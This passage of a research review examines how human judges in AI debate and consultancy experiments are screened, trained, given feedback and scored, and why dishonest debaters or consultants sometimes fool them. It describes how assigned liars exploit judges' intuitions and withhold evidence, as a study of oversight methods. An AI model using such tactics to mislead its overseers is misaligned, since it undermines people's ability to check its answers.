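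The drawback is that every judge in the study is a beginner. The 57.6% is the accuracy of people judging their first such debate, and the design cannot show how they would do on their twentieth. The result is not evidence against training, because nobody received any. Rahman and colleagues' judges each completed about nine debates and seven consultancies on average. Comparing their early and late sessions could show whether accuracy changed, though not whether experience was the cause. Researchers mainly interested in procedures have good reasons to treat carry-over as contamination, but it is the effect that researchers interested in training want to measure.

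### The reply from those who favor training

Panels need competent members, because Condorcet's result reverses when judges are right less than half the time. In the groups of three above, majority voting made the results slightly worse before the debate, when participants were mostly wrong, and helped only once the debate had lifted them above 50%. A jury amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong, and Irving and Askell likewise described debate as an amplifier. Training might move judges over the 50% threshold on questions where debate alone does not.

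Experiments with AI judges support the same conclusion. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared a fixed AI judge with judges trained on the arguments they would face. With the fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. With trained judges, the two procedures were about equally good. Training an AI judge is very different from teaching a person, but the result suggests that the choice of procedure matters most when the judge cannot adapt.

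Checklists also depend on the judge's skill. A form can remind a judge to look for a quotation behind each claim, but the judge still has to notice that the line about Venn counting the sacks fits either explanation. Even the rule that lets Bob reject some human answers works better with good judges. If training reduces the share of wrong answers, Bob needs fewer rejections, and Alice can defend more true claims. UK AISI lists how judges are trained among the design choices in such a protocol.

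Training judges and putting them on panels can be combined, and the gains may reinforce each other. If training raised each judge's accuracy from 58% to 65%, the accuracy of a majority vote of three judges with independent errors would rise from about 62% to 72%, a gain of ten points instead of seven. But the errors may not stay independent, because judges who take the same course may learn the same blind spots, and a debater could then fool the whole panel with one trick. Before putting trained judges on a panel, researchers would need to check whether training had made their mistakes more alike as well as less frequent.

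## Is screening with a short practice enough? Hired judges on QuALITY

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran three experiments on QuALITY with hired judges, relying mainly on selecting good ones. Debate did not help the judges in the first two experiments. It helped a lot in the third, where the judges had done practice debates with the answers revealed. However, the way each group prepared gives little support for the idea that this practice made the difference.

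### One argument each and ninety seconds with the story

In the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid freelance writers to argue for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. The writers never replied to each other, so each "debate" was one statement from each side.

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating. They then took a reading test of about ten minutes, with ten multiple-choice questions on five short passages and a pass mark of 90%. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge. The test measured careful reading but didn't require anyone to weigh one argument against another.

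A smaller pilot group went through a harder selection. In the first stage, 140 workers read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions, and 77 reached the 85% pass mark. In the second stage, 68 of these did at least 24 trial judgments, including extra catch questions. A typical catch question pairs the wrong answer with an unrelated argument, so anyone paying attention should get it right. The 57 workers who qualified beat chance in at least two of the three conditions and missed no more than one catch question. Their verdicts decided the writers' bonuses and helped the researchers choose a time limit, but are not included in the main results.

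In the main task, judges had 90 seconds with the full story and whatever else their condition included, then 30 seconds to choose an answer. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they were right, which came to about $16.40 an hour for a judge with 65% accuracy. After each answer, they immediately learned whether it was right. The paper describes no practice round before the scored questions. About a tenth of the questions were catch questions, and judges who scored below 60% on them lost access to the task.

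Judges alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments. The quotations helped judges, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers of QuALITY. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the remaining questions, accuracy was three to five points lower with quotations and arguments than with just quotations.

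Judges who did at least 50 tasks in a condition improved by about four percentage points. The improvement was about the same when there were no arguments to judge, so the judges were probably getting used to the format or learning to search a story quickly. This is only weak evidence that feedback teaches people to judge debates.

Judges still showed some simple biases despite the reading test and the feedback. Each extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer, and every ten extra words of argument made them about 1.2 points more likely to do so. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length did not indicate which answer was right. Both biases would leave these judges open to judge hacking.

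### A round of replies, and rewards for abstaining

Neither side had to answer the other, which may explain the result. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the arguments from the first experiment.

They also chose their judges more selectively. On Upwork, a freelancing site, 144 people applied and submitted two short pieces of writing, one of them a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The researchers hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. In a pilot, these judges gave verdicts based on the quotations, with or without the arguments, and then again after up to five minutes with the story the quotations came from. The 16 who did best once they could see that story went on to the main experiment. This again favoured good readers, since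 judges got no credit for spotting weak arguments without the story.

In the main experiment, judges had access to the story and up to five minutes per verdict. They gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the replies, then saw their bonus for the question. They answered on a seven-point slider with "abstain" in the middle. At first, a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if it was right and lost 60 cents if it was wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. With these bonuses, judges who were less than about 60% sure would earn more on average by abstaining.

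The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining, some because they did not want to seem indecisive. So the researchers changed the bonuses to 45 cents for a fully confident right answer, minus 55 cents for a wrong one, and 20 cents for abstaining. Under these bonuses, abstaining paid more on average when a judge was less than about 75% sure. The researchers also told judges that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong, and that nobody would lose their place for abstaining often. The table shows the verdicts judges gave at the end of each question.

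| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations, first bonuses | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Story and quotations, abstaining encouraged | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Arguments and replies added, first bonuses | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Arguments and replies added, abstaining encouraged | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

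Neither the arguments nor the replies had a significant effect on accuracy. The new bonuses had no significant effect either when the researchers excluded abstentions, but judges abstained much more often with them. For judges who read arguments, the share of wrong answers fell by 7.4 points and the share of right answers by 7.5, so about half of the answers they gave up would have been right, as expected if they had been guessing. Judges who saw only the story and quotations gave up about two right answers for every wrong one.

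These are small differences among 16 people, and the judges had more experience by the time the bonuses changed. Still, the change shows that judges can become more cautious without lessons in judging. If developers discard uncertain verdicts, paying judges to admit uncertainty may cheaply replace some of the calibration training that other researchers propose.

### Two weeks of preparation with a hidden story

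In the third experiment, Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges and used AI debaters, which in the main test were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of late 2023. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral, and asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. They paid the judges $35 an hour for all work, including training, and the paper mentions no bonus for accuracy.

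In the first week, each judge answered 24 practice questions and saw the correct answer after each one. Half came with debates and half with consultancies. In half of each, the judge read a finished transcript (static), and in the other half, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds (interactive). The practice questions were easy and about articles from the online magazine Slate, while the main test used hard questions about fiction. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether judges could learn on easy questions with known answers and then handle hard questions without known answers.

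In the second week, the judges answered 24 hard questions about fiction without finding out whether they were right. The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, as well as anyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality, which left 21 judges. They did not select on accuracy because real uses of debate would have no answer key. When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was much the same as for agreement.

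This result is useful for screening judges without an answer key, but it relies on most judges being right. If seven out of ten candidates share a misconception, the three who know better will agree least with the others, and the filter will remove them.

The judges needed separate training in calibration. During practice, they saw a score based on a proper scoring rule. The rule should have encouraged them to report their true confidence, but many misunderstood it and thought they would score best by always giving the most extreme answer. The researchers dropped the score, asked in plain words for well-calibrated confidence, and had all the judges play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus for one to two hours.

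### Did the judges improve over time?

Before the main test, the researchers spent five weeks running seven smaller experiments with the same pool of judges to improve the debaters and the experimental procedure. They gave the judges no feedback during this time. In most versions, a debater wrote several candidate arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive.

| Start | Questions | Judgments | What was new |
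|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | 32 | 567 | First test, with GPT-4 |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of four arguments |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | Instructions for debaters to clash more |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | Debaters revise after criticism from another model |
| 30 November | 32 | 578 | Short arguments compared with long ones |
| 7 December | 16 | 318 | Equal total length for debate and consultancy |
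| 12 December | 16 | 241 | Interactive versions only, with new instructions for consultants |
| 20 December (main test) | 47 | 953 | Every expert chooses the best of 16 arguments |

The judges therefore had much more experience than just the 24 practice questions. By the main test, each had made 48 judgments in the first two weeks and, on average, roughly 110 more in the smaller experiments.

Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% from the first experiment to the main test. This may mean that the judges were already good after their initial preparation and learned little from repetition without feedback. But the researchers changed the questions and the debaters every time, so the judges could also have improved while the questions got harder, or tired while better debaters made judging easier.

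In a later and more informative experiment, in January 2024, the judges decided debates between copies of two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. They had more experience than ever, but they were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. At that point, the quality of the debaters seems to have mattered more than further judging experience.

### What the main test found

In the main test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions.

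The judges were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, though they tended to be underconfident in debate. In static debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The same people judged both procedures with the same calibration training, so their calibration depended on the procedure as well as on their preparation. There was no untrained group, so it is unknown how much the calibration game contributed.

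Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge chose the wrong answer, and often found more than one cause. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. In misjudged consultancies, the most common problem, at 74%, was that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the important evidence. More training might help judges read attentively or question a consultant, but it cannot improve the quotations that debaters choose.

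Judges also differed less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because some were much worse than others at catching a dishonest consultant. If that holds generally, screening is more useful when the judge faces a single expert.

Accuracy in debate also rose, to between 95% and 98%, when the researchers pooled several judges' answers to a question and gave more weight to confident ones. Each judge had read a different debate about the same question, so pooling may have reduced the effect of the honest debaters' mistakes as much as the judges'.

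These figures all come from experiments with AI debaters from 2023, whose training encouraged honesty. The debaters often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues worked hard on instructions to stop this. Judging is easier when a debater tends not to defend a wrong answer, so 88% may overstate how well the same judges would do against a model that lies well.

### Did better preparation make the difference?

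| | Single-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | Hidden-story experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 freelancers | 21 recruits |
| Main selection | Short reading test | Application, then the top half of a pilot | Agreement and quality of explanations |
| Practice with answers revealed | None described | Pilot, with results days later | 24 questions |
| Feedback during the main task | After every answer | After every question | None |
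| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per verdict | None |
| Length of debate | One argument each | One argument and one reply each | Three rounds |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | In the interactive versions |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | GPT-4-Turbo |
| What debate had to beat | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy, or the question alone |
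| Benefit from debate | None | None | Ten points over consultancy |

Preparation does not clearly explain the results, because the judges in the first two experiments were in some ways better prepared than Khan and colleagues' judges. The two-turn experiment had the most selective process, with 16 of 144 applicants reaching the main task, compared with 21 of 30 in Khan and colleagues' experiment (though Pareto had already vetted those 30). The judges in both earlier experiments also had feedback throughout, while Khan and colleagues' judges had none after the first week. But Khan and colleagues' judges had more practice in the exact format, a calibration exercise and far more hours of judging debates about stories they could not read.

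Each team also compared conditions using the same pool of judges. Khan and colleagues' judges prepared the same way for debate and consultancy, so preparation alone cannot explain the ten-point gap between the two. Practice might have widened the gap if it helps people more with debates than with consultancies, but measuring that would require a group without practice.

Michael and colleagues, whose judges at New York University reached 84% accuracy with human debaters, also had to explain why their result differed from the earlier ones. They pointed to longer debates, the judge's freedom to question the debaters, and the hidden story. They also warned that accuracy figures from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable, partly because the researchers sampled questions differently. They did not mention judge preparation as a reason, although their judges received feedback after every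 debate.

Khan and colleagues' results weaken two of those three explanations. Interaction made no difference to their human judges. Length may not matter much either, since their AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, though people may need more. That leaves the hidden story as the most plausible explanation. Hiding the story would matter because judges who can search it don't have to rely on the debate. In a survey after the single-turn experiment, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through.

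The experiments' findings are also more consistent than their headline results suggest. In the single-turn experiment, quotations raised accuracy and adding arguments lowered it slightly. Khan and colleagues' AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was also more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Their human judges seem to have worked similarly, since 81% of survey respondents said they relied mostly on quotations. When judges can't see the story, the debaters are their only source of quotations, so debate is bound to look more useful than it does when judges have the text. Some of the benefit may come from having two opponents choose the evidence, and less from their arguing.

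Later studies with people used factual claims about the real world instead of hidden stories, and asked judges what they believed before and after the debate. Debate still beat consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. It also raised accuracy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where each person judged only one session, so debate can help people who have had no practice at judging. The judges in both studies were much less accurate than Khan and colleagues' judges, but the tasks were so different that we can infer almost nothing about training from the gap.

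Screening and a short practice were enough for good results on one task, with the AI debaters of 2023. We don't know whether the judges needed either. Testing this would be fairly easy with Khan and colleagues' static debates, because the transcripts are already public. Researchers could show the same transcripts to three random groups of newcomers: one with no preparation, one that had passed the screening, and one that had passed the screening and done the 24 practice questions.

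## Does feedback after every debate raise accuracy? The New York University experiment

At New York University (NYU), Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate, whereas Khan and colleagues stopped doing so after the first week. The NYU team also asked judges to explain their successes and mistakes, ranked them on a leaderboard, and held group sessions about debates that had gone wrong. Nobody has tried fuller feedback with debate judges. The NYU judges were right in 84% of debates between people, but all of them received the feedback, so this figure doesn't measure how much the feedback helped.

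### Judges who were also debaters

All nineteen participants were NYU employees at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive debating experience. Six belonged to the research team, and three of these had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They debated from February to August 2023, after pilots in autumn 2022.

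Every participant both argued and judged. The 413 debates and consultancies average about 22 sessions per person as a judge and 21 as a debater or consultant, though some people worked much faster than others. Participants had to defend the wrong answer in about half of the sessions where they argued. These judges therefore had experience lying about a story to somebody who hadn't read it, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges.

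Each debate began with the judge giving a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%, as expected, since the judge had not read the story. The two debaters then wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters. The judge saw the statements only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have given them away. After each round the judge wrote comments or questions, updated the probabilities, and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. The debaters could see the probabilities, so they knew whether they were winning.

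Michael and colleagues print one debate about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether he did so because he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, which is the correct answer, or because he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer 70% and complained that the honest debater had not mentioned any arms, although the honest debater had quoted a line about a cache of them. After the second round, the judge admitted the mistake and gave the right answer 60%. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge ended at 99% for the right answer.

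Another judge faced the same question with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer. This judge asked for evidence on the other side, for the opening and closing lines of the story, and for Pashkov's own thoughts. The consultant answered politely for more than ten rounds and never quoted the passage about the stolen car. The judge ended up giving the wrong answer a 60% probability, but remarked that the consultant might be hiding something. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, not as evidence of what was typical.

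### What happened after each debate

After the judge ended the debate, everyone in it saw the correct answer and filled in a form. Judges had to explain in their own words why they had been right or wrong, and rate from 1 to 5 how sound their reasoning seemed in hindsight. They also rated each debater's evidence and clarity, and described any questions or demands they had used to influence the debaters. The debaters, who had read the whole story, rated the judge's reasoning too, so judges could learn something about why they had been wrong.

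The researchers kept separate leaderboards for judges, debaters defending right answers and debaters defending wrong answers. They asked everyone to aim for the highest average score, but hourly pay did not depend on the scores. Sam Bowman, a co-author, described the rewards as "cookies and praise" in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong and discuss how judges and debaters could do better. They discussed a story only after everyone had finished debating or judging it, to avoid giving away the plot. The sessions produced practical advice for judges, such as asking a consultant for the text around a quotation, as well as advice for dishonest consultants.

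Michael and colleagues wanted to estimate how accurate debate is when all the participants play as well as they can, not to test whether feedback raises accuracy. The limiting case is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. With unlimited data, people might get close to it by trial and error. Michael and colleagues could collect only a few hundred sessions, so they used feedback to help judges correct their strategies faster. They note that such feedback may not be available when AI systems debate.

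Feedback was nonetheless part of the larger plan to train judges on questions with known answers. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called it a big open question whether the judges' skill would transfer to harder subjects. The NYU experiment could not test this because all its stories came from the same kind of science fiction.

### How the score rewarded honesty about doubt

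The judges' proper scoring rule was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the final probability they gave the correct answer and *t* was the number of extra rounds. While deciding, judges saw a bar chart of the score they would get if each answer were correct, so they didn't have to calculate logarithms.

Suppose a judge picks the right answer 84% of the time but can't tell the easy debates from the hard ones. Leaving out the penalty for extra rounds, reporting 84% every time gives an average score of

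0.84 × log₂(0.84) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16) ≈ −0.63.

Reporting 95% every time gives

0.84 × log₂(0.95) + 0.16 × log₂(0.05) ≈ −0.75.

Reporting 99% every time gives about −1.08, which is worse than the −1 that a judge would get by reporting 50% and learning nothing.

The judges' actual score in human debates averaged −0.89. They needed 2.7 rounds on average, so the penalty accounts for at most 0.14 of that. Without it, they scored about −0.75, the same as the imaginary judge who always reports 95%. If they had known their own success rate, they could have scored better by putting 84% on their preferred answer every time. Some verdicts clearly deserved more confidence than others, but the judges lost more by being too sure of wrong answers than they gained by being sure of right ones.

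The leaderboard may have contributed to this. The researchers asked judges to aim for the highest average score, and the scoring rule rewards honesty in judges who do. A judge who mainly wants to finish first can sometimes benefit from exaggerating when a safe score would leave them in fifth place. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about combining a proper scoring rule with a public ranking.

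The penalty of 0.05 per round had to be large enough to keep debates from continuing until the debaters had quoted the whole story, at which point the judge would no longer need their arguments. It also had to be small enough that judges would keep going while they were still learning something. Michael and colleagues calculated that a judge at 90% confidence should continue even if another round would raise that confidence by only two percentage points, because the expected score would rise from −0.47 to −0.40, a gain of 0.07 against a penalty of 0.05. Judges still often stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues suspect that they were also discouraged by the time and effort of another round, which the score didn't include.

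### Results

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The remaining 163 sessions used GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, and there accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy.

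Debate between people was more accurate than consultancy and used fewer words. The ten-point difference is narrowly significant (*p* = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. It remains so (*p* = 0.0487) in a check that accounts for which judges took part in which condition. Judges received feedback in both conditions, so the difference is evidence about having a second debater but little evidence about feedback. If anything, the consultancy result shows the limits of feedback, because dishonest consultants fooled judges in 40% of cases even though the judges were experienced, had been coached, and knew that the consultant would be lying half the time.

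The 84% accuracy is closer to the maximum than it looks. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and more wrong than right another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimate from this that even an ideal judge would match the answer key on only about 92.5% of questions. The true ceiling could be a little higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind. So feedback, better debaters and better rules together could have raised accuracy by only eight or nine points.

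Two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. Both were members of the research team and had helped to run the experiment. Two judges with an accuracy of 84% would get all 36 right about once in 500 attempts. The record is less surprising because the pair was picked out afterwards as the best, but luck probably doesn't explain all of it. We can't tell from their record alone whether they had learned to judge well or were simply careful people who knew the task very well.

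Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate judges' skill from chance, and the estimated differences between judges are smaller than those in the raw records. In human debates, the model estimates that a typical judge is right about 86% of the time, a judge one standard deviation above average about 90%, and a judge one standard deviation below about 79%. These differences are still large enough to make screening worthwhile, but much of the gap between judges with perfect records and the rest may be noise from small numbers of debates.

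Calibration was better in debate than in consultancy. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped into bands of ten percentage points. In human debates, judges tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they gave an answer at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time. Developers would be most likely to keep these verdicts. Months of seeing the answers, with the penalty for a confident mistake shown on screen, did not eliminate the overconfidence. Michael and colleagues think that judges may need more training and care at high confidence.

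### Why judges got debates wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Misjudged debates | Misjudged consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
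| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behavior | 13% | 8% |
| Judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge fell for rhetoric or style | 8% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
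| Faulty question or answer key | 13% | 4% |

These percentages describe few cases. They are consistent with totals of 24 misjudged debates and 25 misjudged consultancies, which would make the 38% for inattention nine debates and the 8% for last-minute switches two. The researchers also knew the right answers when they labelled the causes, so the arguments may have looked clearer to them than to the judges.

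Most of the judges' mistakes in debates were ordinary lapses, such as overlooking something, misreading the question, or stopping before the opponent could reply. Michael and colleagues therefore expect further judge training, a better interface or AI assistance to remove some of them. Misjudged consultancies look harder to fix because in about half of them the judge never saw the key evidence. A careful judge who knows what to ask can sometimes get the consultant to reveal it, but the consultant has a strong incentive to make this difficult.

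The mistakes do not seem to have clustered on particular questions either. When the team ran several debates on the same question, the verdicts varied about as much as verdicts across the whole experiment. If judges had all got certain questions wrong, verdicts on the same question would have agreed more often. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the team held only about one and a half debates per question on average.

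Michael and colleagues propose a rule, instead of more training, for judges who stop too soon. The judge would have to continue for at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. This could help in cases like the debate about Pashkov, where a verdict after the first round would have been wrong, with a score of about −1.74.

Stopping after one round or after a switch accounts for eight of the 24 misjudged debates. If the extra round had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to almost 90%. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of those judges had also missed arguments or misread the question, and some would have stuck to the wrong answer. An extra round also gives a dishonest debater another chance to change the mind of a judge who is already right, and Michael and colleagues don't report how many correct verdicts came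 after a single round.

Other experiments offer mixed evidence on longer debates. None of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually made up their minds after the first of the three rounds, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, however, four AI judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. Later rounds may help an AI judge less than a student who has misread a quotation, because the AI judge reads the opening arguments with the same attention every time.

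The rule has a clear advantage over feedback because it works from the first debate, whether or not judges learn from their mistakes. The scoring already rewarded judges for continuing, and they lost points and saw the right answer whenever an early stop went badly, but some still stopped early.

### Did the feedback make them accurate?

The New York University judges received a great deal of feedback and did well, but the experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether feedback helped. Judges in other experiments did well with less. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88% accuracy without any feedback during the main test. This shows that people can reach that level without it, but not that feedback is useless, because the debaters and questions were different.

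The judges also had few mistakes of their own to learn from. Nineteen people judged 154 human debates between them, about eight each, and only about 24 of these ended in a wrong verdict, or roughly one per judge. Including the consultancies and the sessions with GPT-4, each person made an average of about four mistakes in seven months. People can also learn from being right, and the judges could learn from each other's mistakes in the group sessions. Still, this is very little correction compared with what weather forecasters, for example, get in a month.

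Some of the feedback was also misleading. If the debaters' ratings are accurate, the official answer was arguable or wrong in about one debate in eight. A judge who reasoned well in such a debate could still lose points and conclude that their reasoning was wrong.

Even if the judges did improve, what they learned may be useless elsewhere. Michael and colleagues told them to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so repeated feedback could teach them how QuALITY's writers think. In a group of nineteen, a judge might also learn how a particular teammate lies. The platform hid participants' names until everyone had filled in the form, but the form asked people to guess who else had been in the debate. The judges' initial probabilities stayed near 50%, which suggests that they couldn't often guess the answer from the question alone, but they could still have used what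 they had learned about the writers or their teammates later in the debate.

A more encouraging possibility is that the group learned shared rules of conduct. The researchers did not tell judges to punish every lie, since honest debaters sometimes misread the story, but judges still tended to rule heavily against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. If debaters come to expect this, lying becomes riskier and judging easier. Feedback might help such a rule form, but the rule could equally have come from the debate team's habits or from common sense.

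The group sessions are unlikely to explain the 84% accuracy. By the time the sessions became regular, participants already had plenty of experience with human debates, and they spent most of the discussion on consultancy and AI debaters. Any effect should therefore show up mainly in those two conditions, where accuracy was lower. But Michael and colleagues added those conditions later, consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, while human debates had been running since February. New people hired for the summer also changed the mix of judges.

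This timing could bias the comparison between debate and consultancy. Judges who had been there since the spring had months of practice before their first consultancy, whereas the debate average includes their first human debates. The ten-point gap understates the advantage of debate if general experience makes people better judges, but overstates it if the summer recruits were weaker. The statistical model adjusts for who judged, but not for how experienced they were at the time.

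### Was there any improvement over time?

A rise in accuracy from February to August would at least be consistent with learning. Michael and colleagues report accuracy for each condition and for the best judges, but not by month or by the number of debates a judge had completed. Bowman came closest to describing a trend in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he said that the team got accuracy "up to about 84%" towards the later stages. But 84% is the average for all 154 human debates, so if accuracy was lower in the early debates, it must have been above 84% in the later ones. He may just have meant that the procedure worked better after the pilots.

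Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the data needed to examine whether feedback raised accuracy, and NYU's archive holds them. Nobody appears to have used them to publish an analysis of accuracy over time. Such an analysis would need the date of each debate and the identity of the judge. It should compare each judge's early debates with their later ones, because a simple monthly average would mix learning with changes in who was judging.

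Even a careful plot of accuracy over time would be hard to interpret, because the debaters were getting feedback too. Accuracy could stay flat if judges got better at noticing gaps in an argument while dishonest debaters got better at covering them. It could also rise simply because honest debaters learned to choose better quotations.

### How many debates a real test would need

The NYU experiment was also too small to detect a realistic improvement. Suppose judges without feedback are right in 84% of debates and judges with feedback in 90%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of debates needed in each group is then approximately

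*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.84)² ≈ 490.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the first 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. That 0.84 matches the accuracy figure by coincidence. The second bracket measures how much verdicts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference, so halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of debates needed.

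Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates. If these are split into an early and a late half of 77 each, the chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 84% to 90% is only about one in five. For an 80% chance of detection, accuracy would have to rise by around 16 points, say from 76% to 92%. Even if feedback raised accuracy from 84% to the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, a test would need about 220 debates per group to have the same 80% chance of detecting it.

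These figures assume that every verdict is independent, but verdicts from debates that share a judge or a story are not. This generally raises the number of debates needed when researchers assign each judge to only one group. Comparing probability scores could lower that number, because a shift from 60% to 90% on the right answer counts as progress even when the verdict stays the same.

At the NYU team's pace of 413 sessions in seven months, running 980 new debates between people would take nearly 17 months. Reusing the existing debates would be much quicker. They cover about 54 stories, so a judge could read one debate from each without already knowing the plot. Researchers could recruit 40 people and randomly assign half of them to see the correct answer after each of their first 30 debates. Everyone would then judge the remaining 24 without feedback, giving 480 test verdicts per group.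 At ten minutes per session, which averages about 1,000 words, the judging would take about 360 hours in total. The new judges would have to read another judge's questions instead of asking their own, but this limitation would apply to both groups.

The team's expectations about further training have varied. The paper is optimistic, but Bowman warned in slides from around the same time that there may not be "much low-hanging fruit" left on QuALITY after so many months of work. In his talk, he said judges had still confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. He also asked whether people have blind spots that no amount of correction can remove, and thought there was little good evidence either way.

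The group then trained a calibrated AI judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and found that its verdicts became more accurate as they trained the debaters to win. Reviewing this and other work in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that debate would probably need "a lot of humans in the loop, a lot of feedback", with as much investment as developers already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback, because current models were not very good at judging or debating. This supports collecting more human verdicts, but the case would be stronger if someone had measured whether feedback improves them.

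## Can judges be taught to spot evasion and unsupported claims?

The New York University judges learned mainly by finding out afterwards that they had chosen the wrong answer. Researchers can also tell judges beforehand what to look for, which takes much less effort if it works. These instructions have ranged from a single rule about lies to a list of questions for drawing evidence out of a reluctant expert.

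### The rule against caught lies

Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish a debater whenever the opponent shows that a statement was misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. One exposed flaw is enough to lose, however many other arguments the debater has made. A debater who changes arguments halfway also loses. In the example about choosing a holiday, the debater for Alaska can't respond to a good case for Bali by switching to Hawaii.

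This rule keeps debates short. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for leaving any argument unanswered, so a debater can overwhelm an opponent with ten weak points. Under this rule, the opponent needs to refute only the weakest one. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one dull point, and the opponent shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. They thought it would be important to instruct judges explicitly on this. They also saw a difficulty with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated it.

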